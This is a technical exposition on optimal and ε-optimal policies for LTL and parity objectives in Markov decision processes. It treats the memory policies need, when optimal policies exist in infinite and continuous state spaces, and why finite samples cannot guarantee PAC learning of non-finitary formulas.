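### An exact total that needs infinite memory

Infinite memory can be necessary even without a second criterion, if the objective is not an LTL formula. Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) study the objective of making the discounted sum d_0 + d_1λ + d_2λ² + … equal a target t exactly, where d_i is the reward at step i. They give a finite MDP in which an infinite-memory policy achieves this with probability 1, while every finite-memory policy achieves it with probability 0.

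A process with one state is enough to show the effect. At each step the agent chooses a reward of 0 or 1, with λ = 2/3 and t = 1/2. Let r be the discounted sum still needed from the current step onwards. It starts at 1/2, and choosing reward d changes it to (r − d) × 3/2. If the agent chooses 1 whenever r is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, r stays between 0 and 3. After n steps, the amount still missing from the total is r × (2/3)^n, which tends to 0, so the discounted sum is exactly 1/2.

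The first values of r are 1/2, 3/4, 9/8 and 3/16. Whatever the agent chooses, the denominator doubles at every step and the numerator stays odd, so r never takes the same value twice. A deterministic finite-memory policy eventually cycles through the same choices. The sum of the remaining rewards would then also repeat, so such a policy cannot hit the target.

Randomised finite-memory policies fail for a more general reason. Bertrand and colleagues prove that in a finite Markov chain, the probability is 0 that a run hits the target while the sum still needed takes infinitely many values. A finite-memory policy can therefore succeed only through runs on which this sum takes finitely many values. A finite automaton can recognise those runs by checking that the sum never leaves a finite set, which turns the problem into a safety objective in a finite process.

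An optimal policy therefore always exists among finite-memory policies. It can be deterministic, and the memory it needs is polynomial in the numerical values of the rewards and of the denominators of λ and t. Bertrand and colleagues also show that if some policy is optimal among all policies, then either a policy with memory of this size is also optimal or every optimal policy needs infinite memory.

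No one knows how to compute the value over all policies. Any method would also have to decide whether some sequence of rewards hits a given target exactly, which is an unsolved problem even when nothing is random.

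## From 2017: which infinite processes have optimal policies

In the stopping example, no policy maximises the probability of success, but "always continue" maximises the probability of never failing. The probabilities of these two objectives behave differently when a sequence of policies converges.

A process with countably many states is finitely branching if each state has finitely many actions and each action has finitely many possible outcomes. From a given start, such a process has finitely many histories of each length, so we can list them all as h_1, h_2 and so on. A policy assigns a distribution over actions to each history. A sequence of policies converges to a policy π if their action probabilities converge to those of π at every history.

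The policies then form a compact set, meaning that every sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to some policy. To find such a subsequence, we first take one whose action probabilities converge at h_1, then a subsequence of that one whose action probabilities also converge at h_2, and so on. The sequence whose k-th policy is the k-th policy of the k-th subsequence converges at every history.

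A function on a compact set has a maximum if it is upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a limit is never below the limit of the values that lead up to it. The probability of a safety objective is upper semicontinuous, but the probability of reachability may not be.

### Why safety has a best policy

Let S_n(π) be the probability that a run under π avoids the bad set for the first n steps. This is a finite sum of products of action and transition probabilities, so it is continuous in π. As n grows, S_n(π) converges down to P_π(G ¬bad), the probability of avoiding the bad set forever.

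Now take policies π_1, π_2, … whose probabilities of staying safe for ever approach the value V. By compactness we can choose them so that they converge to a policy π. For every n,

S_n(π) = lim_k S_n(π_k) ≥ lim_k P_{π_k}(G ¬bad) = V.

So for every n, π is still safe after n steps with probability at least V. It therefore stays safe forever with probability at least V, so it is optimal.

The proof still works if actions have infinitely many outcomes, because leaving out the least likely ones changes S_n as little as we like. But it requires each state to have finitely many actions.

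F goal is true exactly when G ¬goal is false, so when a sequence of policies converges, the probability of reaching the goal can drop at the limit but cannot rise. It drops in the stopping example, where policies that stop later and later converge to one that never stops. If the goal is absorbing, meaning that a run that reaches it stays there, then F goal, GF goal and FG goal hold on the same runs. The example therefore also rules out a general guarantee that optimal policies exist for Büchi (GF) and co-Büchi (FG) objectives.

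The proof for safety also covers formulas other than G ¬bad. In the definition Tkachev and colleagues use, a formula expresses a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates it. S_n(π) then becomes the probability that a run has no such beginning within its first n steps. One example is "a weak until b", which holds if a U b holds or if a holds for ever. In a finitely branching process, this formula always has an optimal policy, although a U b may have none.

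### Infinitely many choices

Suppose one state offers actions 1, 2, 3 and so on. Action n keeps the process safe for ever with probability 1 − 2^(−n) and otherwise leads to the bad state. As in the stopping example, the supremum of the probability of staying safe is 1, and no policy, randomised or not, attains it.

Compactness fails here. In the sequence "action 1, action 2, action 3, …", the probability of any particular action is eventually 0, so no distribution over the actions can be the limit. Adding an action that stayed safe with probability 1 would provide both the limit and the maximum.

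Kiefer and colleagues analyse a version of this example in which every safe outcome returns the agent to the same choice. The agent, like the gambler who faces the same choice again after each success, has to keep reducing its risk. Every finite-memory policy stays safe for ever with probability 0, but if the agent picks action 7 + k in round k, the probability that it ever fails is at most 2^(−7), or about 0.008.

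We can replace an infinite choice with a sequence of two-way choices, where the nth choice is between taking action n and moving on to the next choice. The process is then finitely branching, but the agent can now keep moving on forever without taking any of the original actions. The objective has to count this as a failure, so it is no longer a safety objective and the theorem does not apply.

### The classification

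Stefan Kiefer, Richard Mayr and Mahsa Shirmohammadi worked out how much memory each objective needs in processes with countably many states, together with Dominik Wojtczak in 2017 and Patrick Totzke in 2019 and 2020. The exact requirements below come from *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020). Rows that do not mention branching apply to both finite and infinite branching.

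| Objective | Is an optimal policy guaranteed? | Memory for an optimal policy, if one exists | Memory for ε-optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | no | none | none |
| Safety, finite branching | yes | none | none |
| Safety, infinite branching | no | none | step counter |
| Büchi | no | none | step counter and one bit |
| Co-Büchi, finite branching | no | none | none |
| Co-Büchi, infinite branching | no | step counter | step counter |
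| General parity | no | step counter and one bit | step counter and one bit |

Each entry lists an amount of memory that is enough for every process of its kind and necessary for some. The policies can always be deterministic. A step counter, which records how many steps the agent has taken, is a very restricted form of infinite memory.

An optimal policy is guaranteed to exist only for safety objectives in finitely branching processes. In the other cases, an optimal policy may not exist, and the table shows only what form it can take when it does.

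The Büchi row may look odd, because an optimal policy needs no memory while near-optimal ones may need an infinite amount. The reason is that the existence of an optimal policy is itself a strong condition on the process. The 2017 proof uses this by building a new process in which optimal policies succeed with probability 1:

1. Keep only the states of positive value from which some policy attains the value.
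2. Keep only those of the agent's moves that preserve the value.
3. Multiply the probability of each random transition from s to t by V(t)/V(s).

For example, suppose s has value 0.5 and leads with equal probability to states with values 0.9 and 0.1. In the new process, these transitions have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the agent plays optimally, these are the probabilities of the transitions conditional on the run satisfying the objective. The construction works for any objective that does not depend on a finite beginning of the run, including all parity objectives.

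From every state of the new process, the agent can visit the Büchi goal set infinitely often with probability 1. So it can reach the set once with probability 1, and a single memoryless policy does this from all states. After each visit the agent is again in one of these states, so the same policy brings it back infinitely often. In the original process, this policy attains the value from every state that has an optimal policy.

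If no optimal policy exists, every return to the goal may carry some risk. The agent must then reduce the risk with each return, which may require memory.

### The ladder

The 2017 paper uses a chain of states s_0, s_1, s_2, … to show that a policy may need infinite memory even to succeed with probability 1. From s_i, the agent can move to s_{i+1} or to r_i. From r_i, the run goes to a state t with probability 2^(−i) and otherwise returns to s_0. From t, it always returns to s_0.

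Each rung has the number 1, each state r_i has 2, and t has 3. The agent therefore wins if it steps off infinitely often but visits t only finitely often. As a formula, this is GF r ∧ FG ¬t, where r holds in every state r_i.

Suppose in round k the agent climbs to s_k and then steps off. It visits t in that round with probability 2^(−k). As in the repeated wait-or-commit game, these probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the agent visits t only finitely often. Every round ends, so the agent also steps off infinitely often. It therefore wins with probability 1.

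An agent with finite memory wins with probability 0. If it steps off infinitely often, it returns to s_0 infinitely often, and at least one memory value m recurs there infinitely often. Each time the agent starts from s_0 with memory value m, it has the same positive probability of visiting t before it returns. So with probability 1 it visits t infinitely often and loses. If the agent steps off only finitely often, it eventually climbs forever and loses because the only recurring number is 1.

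For example, an agent that always steps off at rung 20 visits t about once in a million rounds, which is still infinitely often.

The ladder has infinitely many states, but Kiefer and colleagues show that a finite system with one counter can produce it. Each climb adds 1 to the counter. After the agent steps off, the system tosses a fair coin for each unit on the counter and visits t only if every toss comes up heads.

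Even a memoryless policy for a one-counter process must specify an action for infinitely many counter values, so an agent can store the policy only if it has a finite description. In 2025 Michal Ajdarów, James Main, Petr Novotný and Mickael Randour studied policies that divide the counter values into intervals and make the same choices throughout each interval. They gave algorithms for checking whether a given policy of this kind reaches a target with high enough probability and for deciding whether any such policy does.

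### The answer to Hill's question

On the ladder, the agent can use a step counter instead of counting rounds. It numbers its steps from 1 and, at step n, leaves rung s_i if i is at least 2 log₂ n. The risk of visiting t when it leaves is then at most 1/n². It leaves at most once per step, so the expected number of visits to t is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is less than 2. The agent still leaves the ladder in every round, because its rung number i grows faster than 2 log₂ n as it climbs. This policy also wins with probability 1.

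Hill had asked whether policies of this kind, which use only the current state and the step number, can always come within ε of the value for Büchi objectives. In 2019 Kiefer and colleagues constructed a process in which the value is 1 but every such policy, even a randomised one, succeeds with probability 0.

In the construction, the run passes a series of trees and enters the n-th tree, which has height n, with probability 1/n. Inside a tree, the agent repeatedly chooses between going down and going up. Going down can lead to a goal state but takes the agent through dangerous states, each with some probability of permanent failure. Going up avoids the dangerous states but also misses the goal states.

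The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so an agent with at least some fixed chance of visiting a goal state in each tree it enters makes infinitely many visits unless it fails first. An agent that always goes down has such a chance, but it meets so many dangerous states that it fails with probability 1, while one that always goes up never visits a goal state.

With one bit of memory, the agent can go down until it visits a goal state in the current tree, then go up for the rest of that tree. In each tree, it is as likely to visit a goal state as the agent that always goes down, and it takes no risks after the first visit. For every ε > 0, some deterministic one-bit policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε.

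A step counter cannot replace this bit. Two runs can be in the same state at the same step even though only one has already visited a goal state in the current tree. An agent without the bit has to treat them alike.

Kiefer and colleagues also prove that one bit of memory is enough for ε-optimal Büchi policies in any acyclic process, where no run visits the same state twice. Including the step number in the state makes any process acyclic, so a step counter and one bit are always enough.

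Some processes need both a step counter and finite memory. The trees show that a step counter alone can fail. Finite memory alone can fail in a modified ladder where t is a permanent failure and s_0 is the goal. A finite-memory agent again wins with probability 0, while an agent whose risks shrink fast enough can win with probability close to 1.

### More than one way to win

A general parity objective can offer several ways to win, one for each even number. A run that wins through 4, for example, visits states numbered 4 infinitely often and higher-numbered states only finitely often. Kiefer and colleagues prove that a step counter and one bit of memory are enough, however many numbers there are. The agent needs no extra memory to record which number it is aiming at, even though it can lose if it keeps switching between targets.

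The proof first adds the step counter and the bit to the state. For each even number e, it then finds a memoryless rule and two regions, one inside the other. The rule wins through e with probability at least 1 − γ from every state in the outer region and at least 1 − γ² from every state in the inner region, where γ is a small error.

Let x be the probability that a run that starts in the inner region never leaves the outer one. If a run does leave, its chance of winning through e is then below 1 − γ. So

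1 − γ² ≤ x + (1 − x)(1 − γ), and hence x ≥ 1 − γ.

The agent follows the rule for e throughout the outer region. Everywhere else it heads for the inner regions, which is a reachability problem and needs no further memory. Once it is in an inner region, its state determines which number it aims for, and that number probably never has to change.

This gives ε-optimal policies from any finite set of starting states. If an optimal policy exists, a similar construction with infinitely many rounds produces one with the same memory.

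### Continuous state spaces

Many engineering models have uncountably many states because positions, speeds or energy levels vary continuously. Tkachev and colleagues describe a power network in which two towns share a nuclear power plant and each has its own wind farm and energy store. The state is the pair of energy levels in the stores. Each day the operator chooses the load on the plant and how to divide its output between the towns.

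In such a process, some rules for choosing actions do not give the formula a probability. Suppose a vehicle's position is random and the agent brakes exactly when the position lies in a set A. If A is so irregular that no length can be assigned to it, the event "the agent brakes" may have no probability. A policy therefore has to be a measurable function of the history. The usual requirement is Borel measurability, which is based on sets built from intervals by complements and countable unions, but in some processes no Borel-measurable rule picks an allowed action in every state. Tkachev and colleagues therefore use the larger class of universally measurable policies, which still give every formula a probability.

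They reduce LTL objectives to two problems on a product of the process and an automaton: reaching a set of states, or visiting one set infinitely often and another only finitely often. They describe their treatment of reachability as comprehensive, but have only partial results for repeated visits.

They call a process "continuous" if its action space is compact, the set of allowed state–action pairs is closed (it contains its own limit points) and the distribution of the next state varies continuously with the current state and action. If the safe set is also closed, the agent can choose a best action in every state and attain the highest probability of staying safe for ever, as it can in a countable process with finite action sets.

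The same conditions do not guarantee an optimal policy for reachability. Suppose the state is a number x from 0 to 1, or one of two final states, goal and failure. The agent can stop, which leads to goal with probability x and to failure otherwise, or continue, which changes x to (1 + x)/2. This process is "continuous" in their sense and has a compact state space. An agent that starts at x = 0 and always continues passes through 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on without reaching 1. As in the stopping example, the value is 1 and no policy attains it.

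Kazemi and Soudjani (2020), in *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, look for policies that maximise the probability of an LTL formula in processes with general state spaces. They remark that proving the existence of an optimal policy is an open problem, and cite earlier proofs that ε-optimal policies exist. If the question is whether every process they consider has an optimal policy, the answer is no, because their definition includes the process just described and, since they allow countable state spaces, the original stopping example. Neither example shows which further conditions on the process and the formula would guarantee an optimal policy.

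Some results about the form of optimal policies carry over to infinite processes. Kazemi and Soudjani prove that if an optimal policy exists for an LTL formula, the agent needs to remember only the state of the automaton. Ornstein's theorem on ε-optimal policies fails in uncountable state spaces, but Kiefer and colleagues note that if optimal policies for reachability exist, a single memoryless policy can be optimal from every starting state.

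An optimal policy also exists, trivially, when the formula has value 0, because every policy is then optimal. In one of Kazemi and Soudjani's case studies, a cart has to reach a target area while keeping a pole within 12 degrees of upright for ever. At every step the model adds a normally distributed disturbance to the pole's angular velocity. The pole stays up at the next step only if this velocity falls within an interval of fixed length, and the disturbance always has at least some fixed positive probability of pushing it outside. So under every policy the pole eventually falls with probability 1, and the formula has value 0.

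Kazemi and Soudjani nevertheless report a learned lower bound of 0.9526 on the best satisfaction probability. They trained the policy on episodes of 500 steps, and the bound can hold only for runs of limited length. The policy may well be good over that length, since a disturbance large enough to topple the pole at once can be extremely rare.

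## From 2021: why finite runs cannot settle infinite-horizon satisfaction

Finite runs gave a misleading figure in the cart-and-pole study, which has a continuous state space, and they can be just as misleading in a process with two states.

An agent that knows the transition probabilities of a finite process can compute an optimal policy without running anything, but one that has only rollouts faces three obstacles. First, a single rollout may not settle whether the formula is true. Second, even many rollouts may fail to distinguish a process in which a policy always succeeds from one in which it always fails. Third, for most formulas, no learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a number of samples fixed in advance.

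### What one finite run can show

A finite run is a bad prefix of a formula if every infinite continuation violates the formula, and a good prefix if every infinite continuation satisfies it. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart used these definitions in a three-valued semantics for runtime monitoring, the checking of a system while it runs. Their monitor returns "true" after a good prefix, "false" after a bad one and "inconclusive" after any other finite run.

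| Formula | Good prefixes | Bad prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| a ∧ X a | a holds at steps 0 and 1 | a fails at step 0 or step 1 |
| F a | a has held | none |
| G ¬d | none | d has held |
| a U b | b has held, and a at every step before it | neither a nor b holds at some step, and b has not held before |
| GF p | none | none |
| FG q | none | none |

For GF p, the monitor's verdict is always "inconclusive", because the number of times a robot has visited p so far, whether zero or a million, doesn't determine whether it will visit p infinitely often.

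A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix. In 1985 Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider contrasted safety properties with liveness properties, such as F a, GF p and FG q, which have no bad prefixes. They proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a U b holds exactly when the safety property "a weak until b" and the liveness property F b both hold. A finite run can show that "a weak until b" is violated, but not that F b is.

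The distinction between safety and liveness doesn't show which formulas a finite run can confirm. F a and GF p are both liveness properties, but a finite run can confirm only F a. Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli's 1987 classification adds a class of guarantee formulas, for which every satisfying run has a good prefix, meaning a finite prefix whose every infinite continuation satisfies the formula.

A formula that is both a safety and a guarantee formula is finitary, which means that for some fixed horizon H, the first H labels always decide it. If there were undecided finite runs of every length, then some infinite run would stay undecided, by König's lemma, since each step has only finitely many possible labels. This is impossible because every infinite run that satisfies the formula has a good prefix, and every one that violates it has a bad prefix.

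These verdicts all take every possible continuation of the run into account. An agent that knows its process can conclude more. In the earlier example with the detour, an agent that has reached the good region and keeps crossing between the two rooms satisfies GF p ∧ G ¬d with probability 1, although no finite part of its run is a good prefix. To draw this conclusion, the agent has to know that its actions cannot lead out of the region, which it cannot prove from a record of past visits.

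Taking many rollouts does not remove these limits. The fraction of n-step rollouts that reach a estimates the probability of reaching a within n steps, which is a lower bound on the probability of F a. The fraction that avoid d for n steps estimates an upper bound on the probability of G ¬d. For GF p, the rollouts give neither a lower nor an upper bound without further knowledge of the process.

### A rare exit

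Suppose a process consists of a room and a permanent failure state. In the room, the action "stay" leads to failure with probability p and otherwise keeps the agent in the room. The formula is G ¬failure. If p = 0, "always stay" satisfies it with probability 1. If p = 10^(−6), the agent is still in the room after n steps with probability (1 − p)^n, which tends to 0 as n grows, so "always stay" satisfies the formula with probability 0.

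Now suppose someone records 1,000 rollouts of 1,000 steps each. If p = 10^(−6), the probability that none of them contains an exit is

(1 − 10^(−6))^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

So a policy that is certain to fail produces a record with no failures more than a third of the time. A single rollout of a million steps would be no better, because this probability depends only on the total number of steps in the room.

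More data narrows the range of plausible values of p, but only an exit can settle whether p is 0, by showing that it is positive. After a million steps with no exit, the agent can reject every p above about 3 × 10^(−6) at the 5 per cent level, and after a billion, every p above about 3 × 10^(−9). However long the agent runs without an exit, the remaining range contains 0, where the satisfaction probability is 1, and some positive numbers, where it is 0.

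This difficulty does not arise over a fixed, finite horizon. The probability of staying in the room for 1,000 steps is 1 if p = 0 and 0.999 if p = 10^(−6). More generally, if an agent's estimate of the probability that the next state lies in any given set is wrong by at most η, then its estimate of the probability of any event decided by the first H steps is wrong by at most Hη. This bound grows with H, so it gives no guarantee when H is infinite.

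The value can jump too. Suppose the agent also has an action, "leave", which leads to a permanently safe place with probability 0.9 and to failure otherwise. If p = 0, staying for ever is optimal and the value is 1. If p is positive, however small, staying for ever is the worst policy; the agent does best to leave at once, and the value is 0.9.

A new transition can also raise the value. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives an example in which the agent must visit a target infinitely often. One option succeeds with probability 1/2. The other leads to a part of the process where each repetition of an action reaches a target state with probability β. If β = 0, the second option always fails and the value is 1/2. If β is positive, the agent returns to the target infinitely often with probability 1, so the value is 1.

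In a finite process, the value jumps only when a transition appears or disappears. As long as the set of possible transitions stays the same, the end components do too, and each deterministic memoryless policy on the product has a probability of reaching the winning set W that varies continuously with the transition probabilities. The value is the largest of these finitely many probabilities, so it also varies continuously.

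A small change in transition probabilities can still greatly change the probability of satisfying a formula. Suppose a state leads to the goal with probability 10^(−6), to failure with probability 2 × 10^(−6), and otherwise back to itself. The agent then eventually reaches the goal with probability 1/3. Swapping the two small probabilities raises this to 2/3, although each changes by only 10^(−6).

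### Which formulas an agent can learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent has to learn a good policy from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities. Researchers had noticed that learning was slow or unreliable for objectives with an infinite horizon, but Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) gave the first general analysis for LTL in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. They determined exactly which LTL formulas allow a guarantee that holds in every finite process.

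They consider a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. For every ε > 0 and δ between 0 and 1, the algorithm must return an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples must be at most a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions. The polynomial may depend on the formula but not on the transition probabilities, since the agent doesn't know them.

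Yang and colleagues assume conditions that make learning easier for the algorithm. It may use a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action, and the policy it returns may use the whole history. If learning is impossible under these conditions, it is also impossible for an agent that has to move through the process step by step.

They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary. An agent can therefore learn a ∧ X a, or "a holds for the first 100 steps", with a guarantee, but no algorithm can offer that guarantee for F a, G a, GF a or FG a.

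The proof for F h uses two processes that look almost alike. In both, the agent starts in a state g and has two actions. In the first process, action 1 leads to h with probability p, action 2 leads to a dead end q with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. The second process swaps the two actions. Always choosing action 1 in the first process, or action 2 in the second, reaches h with probability 1.

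For ε below 1/2, no policy is ε-optimal in both processes. An agent leaves g at some point with probability 1, and its experience up to that point has the same distribution in both. The action that takes it out of g leads to h in one process and to q in the other. So for any policy, the probabilities of success in the two processes add up to 1, which means at least one of them is no more than 1/2.

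If none of the learner's samples leads out of g, its data are equally likely in both processes. In at least one of the two, it then returns a good policy with probability at most 1/2. All N samples stay in g with probability at least (1 − p)^N, so in that process the learner fails with probability at least (1 − p)^N / 2. To keep this below δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is 1,609 samples if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p = 10^(−6). The number grows without limit as p tends to 0, so no finite bound, polynomial or otherwise, works for all p. With a million samples and p = 10^(−8), for example, the learner sees no exit 99 per cent of the time.

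To extend the proof to every formula that is not finitary, Yang and colleagues look for a block of labels that can repeat any number of times without settling whether the run satisfies the formula. If the formula is not a guarantee formula, some satisfying run repeats such a block for ever, but after any number of repetitions it could still switch to a continuation that violates the formula. If the formula is not a safety formula, some violating run repeats a block for ever, but could always switch to a continuation that satisfies the formula. At least one of these cases applies to every formula that is not finitary. Yang and colleagues find these runs in the formula's Rabin automaton, as an accepting cycle with a path to a rejecting one or the reverse.

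They then label the two processes so that the agent satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches h. For GF p, the label p holds in g and h but not in q. While the agent waits in g, p holds at every step, but satisfying the formula still depends on whether the agent moves to h or q. For G ¬d, the label d holds only in q.

In the other direction, Yang and colleagues turn a finitary formula into a finite automaton and give a reward of 1 when it accepts. The agent then maximises its expected reward over H steps, a problem for which PAC algorithms already existed. If the product of the decision process and the automaton has S states and A actions, the number of samples needed is of order SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε, up to logarithmic factors. S can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but it doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

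The theorem rules out a single bound for all processes, but it does not rule out learning in any particular one. In the paper's two processes, a learner that keeps sampling will eventually see an exit and can then choose the right action. Until then, it has no evidence of how much longer it needs to sample.

### Experiments on the two processes

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing methods, which combined five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning algorithms. One of the five comes from Sadigh and colleagues, who reward visits to states that the automaton requires infinitely often and penalise visits to states that it allows only finitely often. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, their method finds one, provided the penalty is large enough and the discount factor, which sets the weight of future rewards, is close enough to 1. The penalty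 and discount factor needed depend on the process.

One test used the formula F h on a process of the kind in the proof, with five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and between 10 and 100,000 samples. The other used a grid world adapted from a case study by Sadigh and colleagues. A robot in this grid has to reach a goal, but some cells trap it permanently, and in others its moves often fail. For each setting, Yang and colleagues repeated the training to estimate how often the method returned a policy within 0.1 of the optimum.

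For every p, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but harder processes needed more samples. The other methods and the grid world gave similar results. Yang and colleagues say the number of samples needed for a success rate of 0.9 grows exponentially as p falls. The lower bound in their proof grows in proportion to 1/p, from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to 1,609 at p = 0.001. The tested values of p shrink by a constant factor, so growth in proportion to 1/p would also look exponential from one value to the next.

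The theorem does not depend on experiments, and Yang and colleagues chose the first process because it is hard. The tests are useful mainly because they show the dependence on p at ordinary values such as 0.1 and 0.01, rather than only in the limit. An agent that doesn't know p can't tell which curve applies to it.

### A parallel result for safety formulas

At about the same time, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety formulas. Their intuition is that a learner will very probably see the same transitions if the process changes slightly. Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms, one perfectly safe and one that it has a 10^(−9) probability of leaving at each step. The agent may spend years in both without seeing any difference, although choosing the safe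 room succeeds with probability 1 and choosing the other succeeds with probability 0.

They count samples differently. Their algorithm returns a policy after every step, and they count the policies that are not ε-optimal over an infinite run. Yang and colleagues say they could adapt their own proof to this measure, so the difference matters little.

The more important difference between the two results is their scope. Alur and colleagues show that some safety formula is not learnable. Other safety formulas, such as a ∧ X a, are learnable, so this result cannot locate the boundary between learnable and unlearnable formulas. Yang and colleagues construct a pair of processes for every formula that is not finitary, so they can say whether each formula is learnable.

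### What a known lower bound restores

The counterexamples depend on transitions of arbitrarily small probability. Suppose the agent knows that every transition is either impossible or has probability at least 0.01. The probability that a possible transition never occurs in 459 samples is then at most 0.99^459, or about 0.0099. So if 459 samples of a state and action never lead to a given state, the agent can rule out that transition at the 1 per cent level. In the rare-exit example, 459 steps without an exit are enough to conclude, at that level, that p = 0 and that "always stay" is safe for ever.

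A transition with probability at least β goes unseen in n samples with probability at most δ if n ≥ log δ / log(1 − β). To be right about all transitions, the agent has to divide δ among them. A process with 10 states and 4 actions has 400 possible transitions, so an overall error of 1 per cent allows 0.000025 for each. With β = 0.01, this takes 1,055 samples for each state and action, only a little over twice as many as for a single transition at 1 per cent error.

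Once the agent knows which transitions are possible, it can find the accepting end components from the graph alone. It then only has to estimate the probability of reaching them. At this stage, small changes in the transition probabilities no longer make the satisfaction probability jump, so good estimates of the transition probabilities lead to a good policy.

Voloshin and colleagues base their learning algorithm on this division. They assume a generative model, a known lower bound β on the non-zero transition probabilities, and costs that are strictly positive. The number of samples they need for each state and action is, up to constants and logarithms,

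1/β + (1/ε_V²) × [ S²V̄⁴ / (c_min² ε_φ⁴) + λ² Σ_i A_i² c_max² / (1 − Δ_i)² ].

The first term comes from finding the accepting end components. The second comes from finding a good route to them. In it, ε_φ and ε_V are the permitted errors in probability and in cost, S is the number of states, V̄ is an upper bound on the value function, which measures the expected cost, and c_min and c_max are the lowest and highest costs of a step. The third comes from keeping running costs low inside each component i, which has A_i states. Δ_i is close to 1 if the agent's starting point in the component affects its position for a long time, and λ is the weight on long-run costs.

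With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy is then within ε_φ of the highest satisfaction probability. The earlier objection that a lowest-cost policy may not exist applies to the guarantee on cost but not to the one on probability. The second term scales with 1/ε_φ⁴, so reducing ε_φ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies that term by 10,000.

Voloshin and colleagues found their bound pessimistic. In a version of the game Pac-Man, the agent has to collect food eventually and avoid a ghost for ever. The theory requires about 350 samples for each state and action just to find the end components, but the algorithm found a good policy after 11. Eleven samples miss a transition of probability 0.1 almost a third of the time. Their test runs also lasted at most 100 steps, too short to check whether the agent avoids the ghost for ever.

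The lower bound β cannot come from the samples, as the rare exit shows, so it has to come from another source, such as the simulator's code or the machine's design. If the bound is wrong, the guarantee fails completely. An agent that assumes a bound of 0.01 when the exit has probability 10^(−6) will mistake a policy that fails with probability 1 for one that succeeds with probability 1.

Other kinds of knowledge can replace β. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a mixing time T, roughly the time a run takes to show its long-run behaviour. Wagner and colleagues report that the total number of samples is of order S³AT³/ε⁴ and that the agent can collect them by acting in the process, without a generative model.

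Another option is an algorithm that gives a weaker assurance. Yang and colleagues describe one by Pranav Ashok, Jan Křetínský and Maximilian Weininger (2019) for guarantee formulas. It runs within a given time budget and returns a policy and an error bound for it. In the worst case that bound is 1, which is uninformative.

### Two quantities instead of one

Wagner and colleagues ask how much an agent needs to know in constrained recurrence problems, where the agent maximises the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often while visiting a second set infinitely often with probability at least q. For example, a robot may have to keep servicing several locations and keep returning to its charging station.

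An optimal policy exists whenever some policy meets the constraint, but it may need a coin toss at the start. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, the agent can stay where it is or leave, and leaving is equally likely to end in the target or in a forbidden state. The agent has to avoid the forbidden state with probability at least 0.9, so it should leave with probability 0.2. A memoryless policy can't do this, because it either stays for ever or eventually leaves with probability 1. The agent can do it by tossing a biased coin once, at the start, to decide whether to leave. Wagner and colleagues prove that a random choice between two memoryless policies is always enough.

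Their learning algorithm also uses a generative model. It needs an upper bound B on the transient time, which is the longest expected time, over all starting states and all deterministic memoryless policies, before the run enters states to which it keeps returning. Its guarantee also depends on a lower bound p on the non-zero probabilities of transitions inside maximal end components. With both bounds, the number of samples for each state and action is of order

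1/p + B/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. The returned policy then meets the constraint and reaches the optimum with an error of at most ε each, with high probability.

The bound B rules out rare exits. In the room with an exit of probability 10^(−6), an agent that always stays needs a million steps on average before it settles in the failure state, so B is at least a million. An agent that knows that B is at most 1,000 can therefore exclude every exit probability between 0 and 0.001.

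A bound on the transient time does not address rare returns. In the construction where the value jumps from 1/2 to 1, every policy settles within two steps whatever β is, because the agent keeps returning both to the target and to the states between visits. The bound therefore does not constrain β. Wagner and colleagues turn this construction into a lower bound. For every p, they give a family of processes with B at most 3. In at least some of these processes, a learner that returns a policy within 1/8 of the optimum with probability at least 3/4 needs on the order of 1/p samples for each state and action.

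For reachability, B/ε² samples are enough, again up to logarithmic factors. An infinite horizon adds the term 1/p, which accounts for the samples needed to find out where the agent can return for ever. With p = 0.01, B = 100 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, 1/p is 100 and B/ε² is 10,000. The 1/p term dominates only if some returns are very rare.

If the agent does not know B and p, Wagner and colleagues let it guess. After N samples for each state and action, it runs the algorithm with B = N^(1/4) and ε = N^(−1/4). The guess for B is eventually large enough. From then on, the probabilities of failure have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many attempts fail. The policies therefore approach the optimum, but the agent never learns whether its current guess is large enough.

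### Guessing until the policy is optimal

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for reachability. With probability 1, there is a finite stage after which every policy its algorithm returns is exactly optimal.

In stage k, the algorithm assumes that every non-zero transition probability is at least 2^(−k). It simulates the process, estimates the transition probabilities, and looks for sets of states that the agent seems unable to leave. If the assumed lower bound is correct and the algorithm runs enough simulations, the stage produces a policy within 2^(−k) of the optimum with probability at least 1 − 2^(−k).

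A finite process has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so a positive gap separates the best of them from the best non-optimal one. Once 2^(−k) is smaller than this gap, any such policy within 2^(−k) of the optimum is optimal. The failure probabilities of the stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

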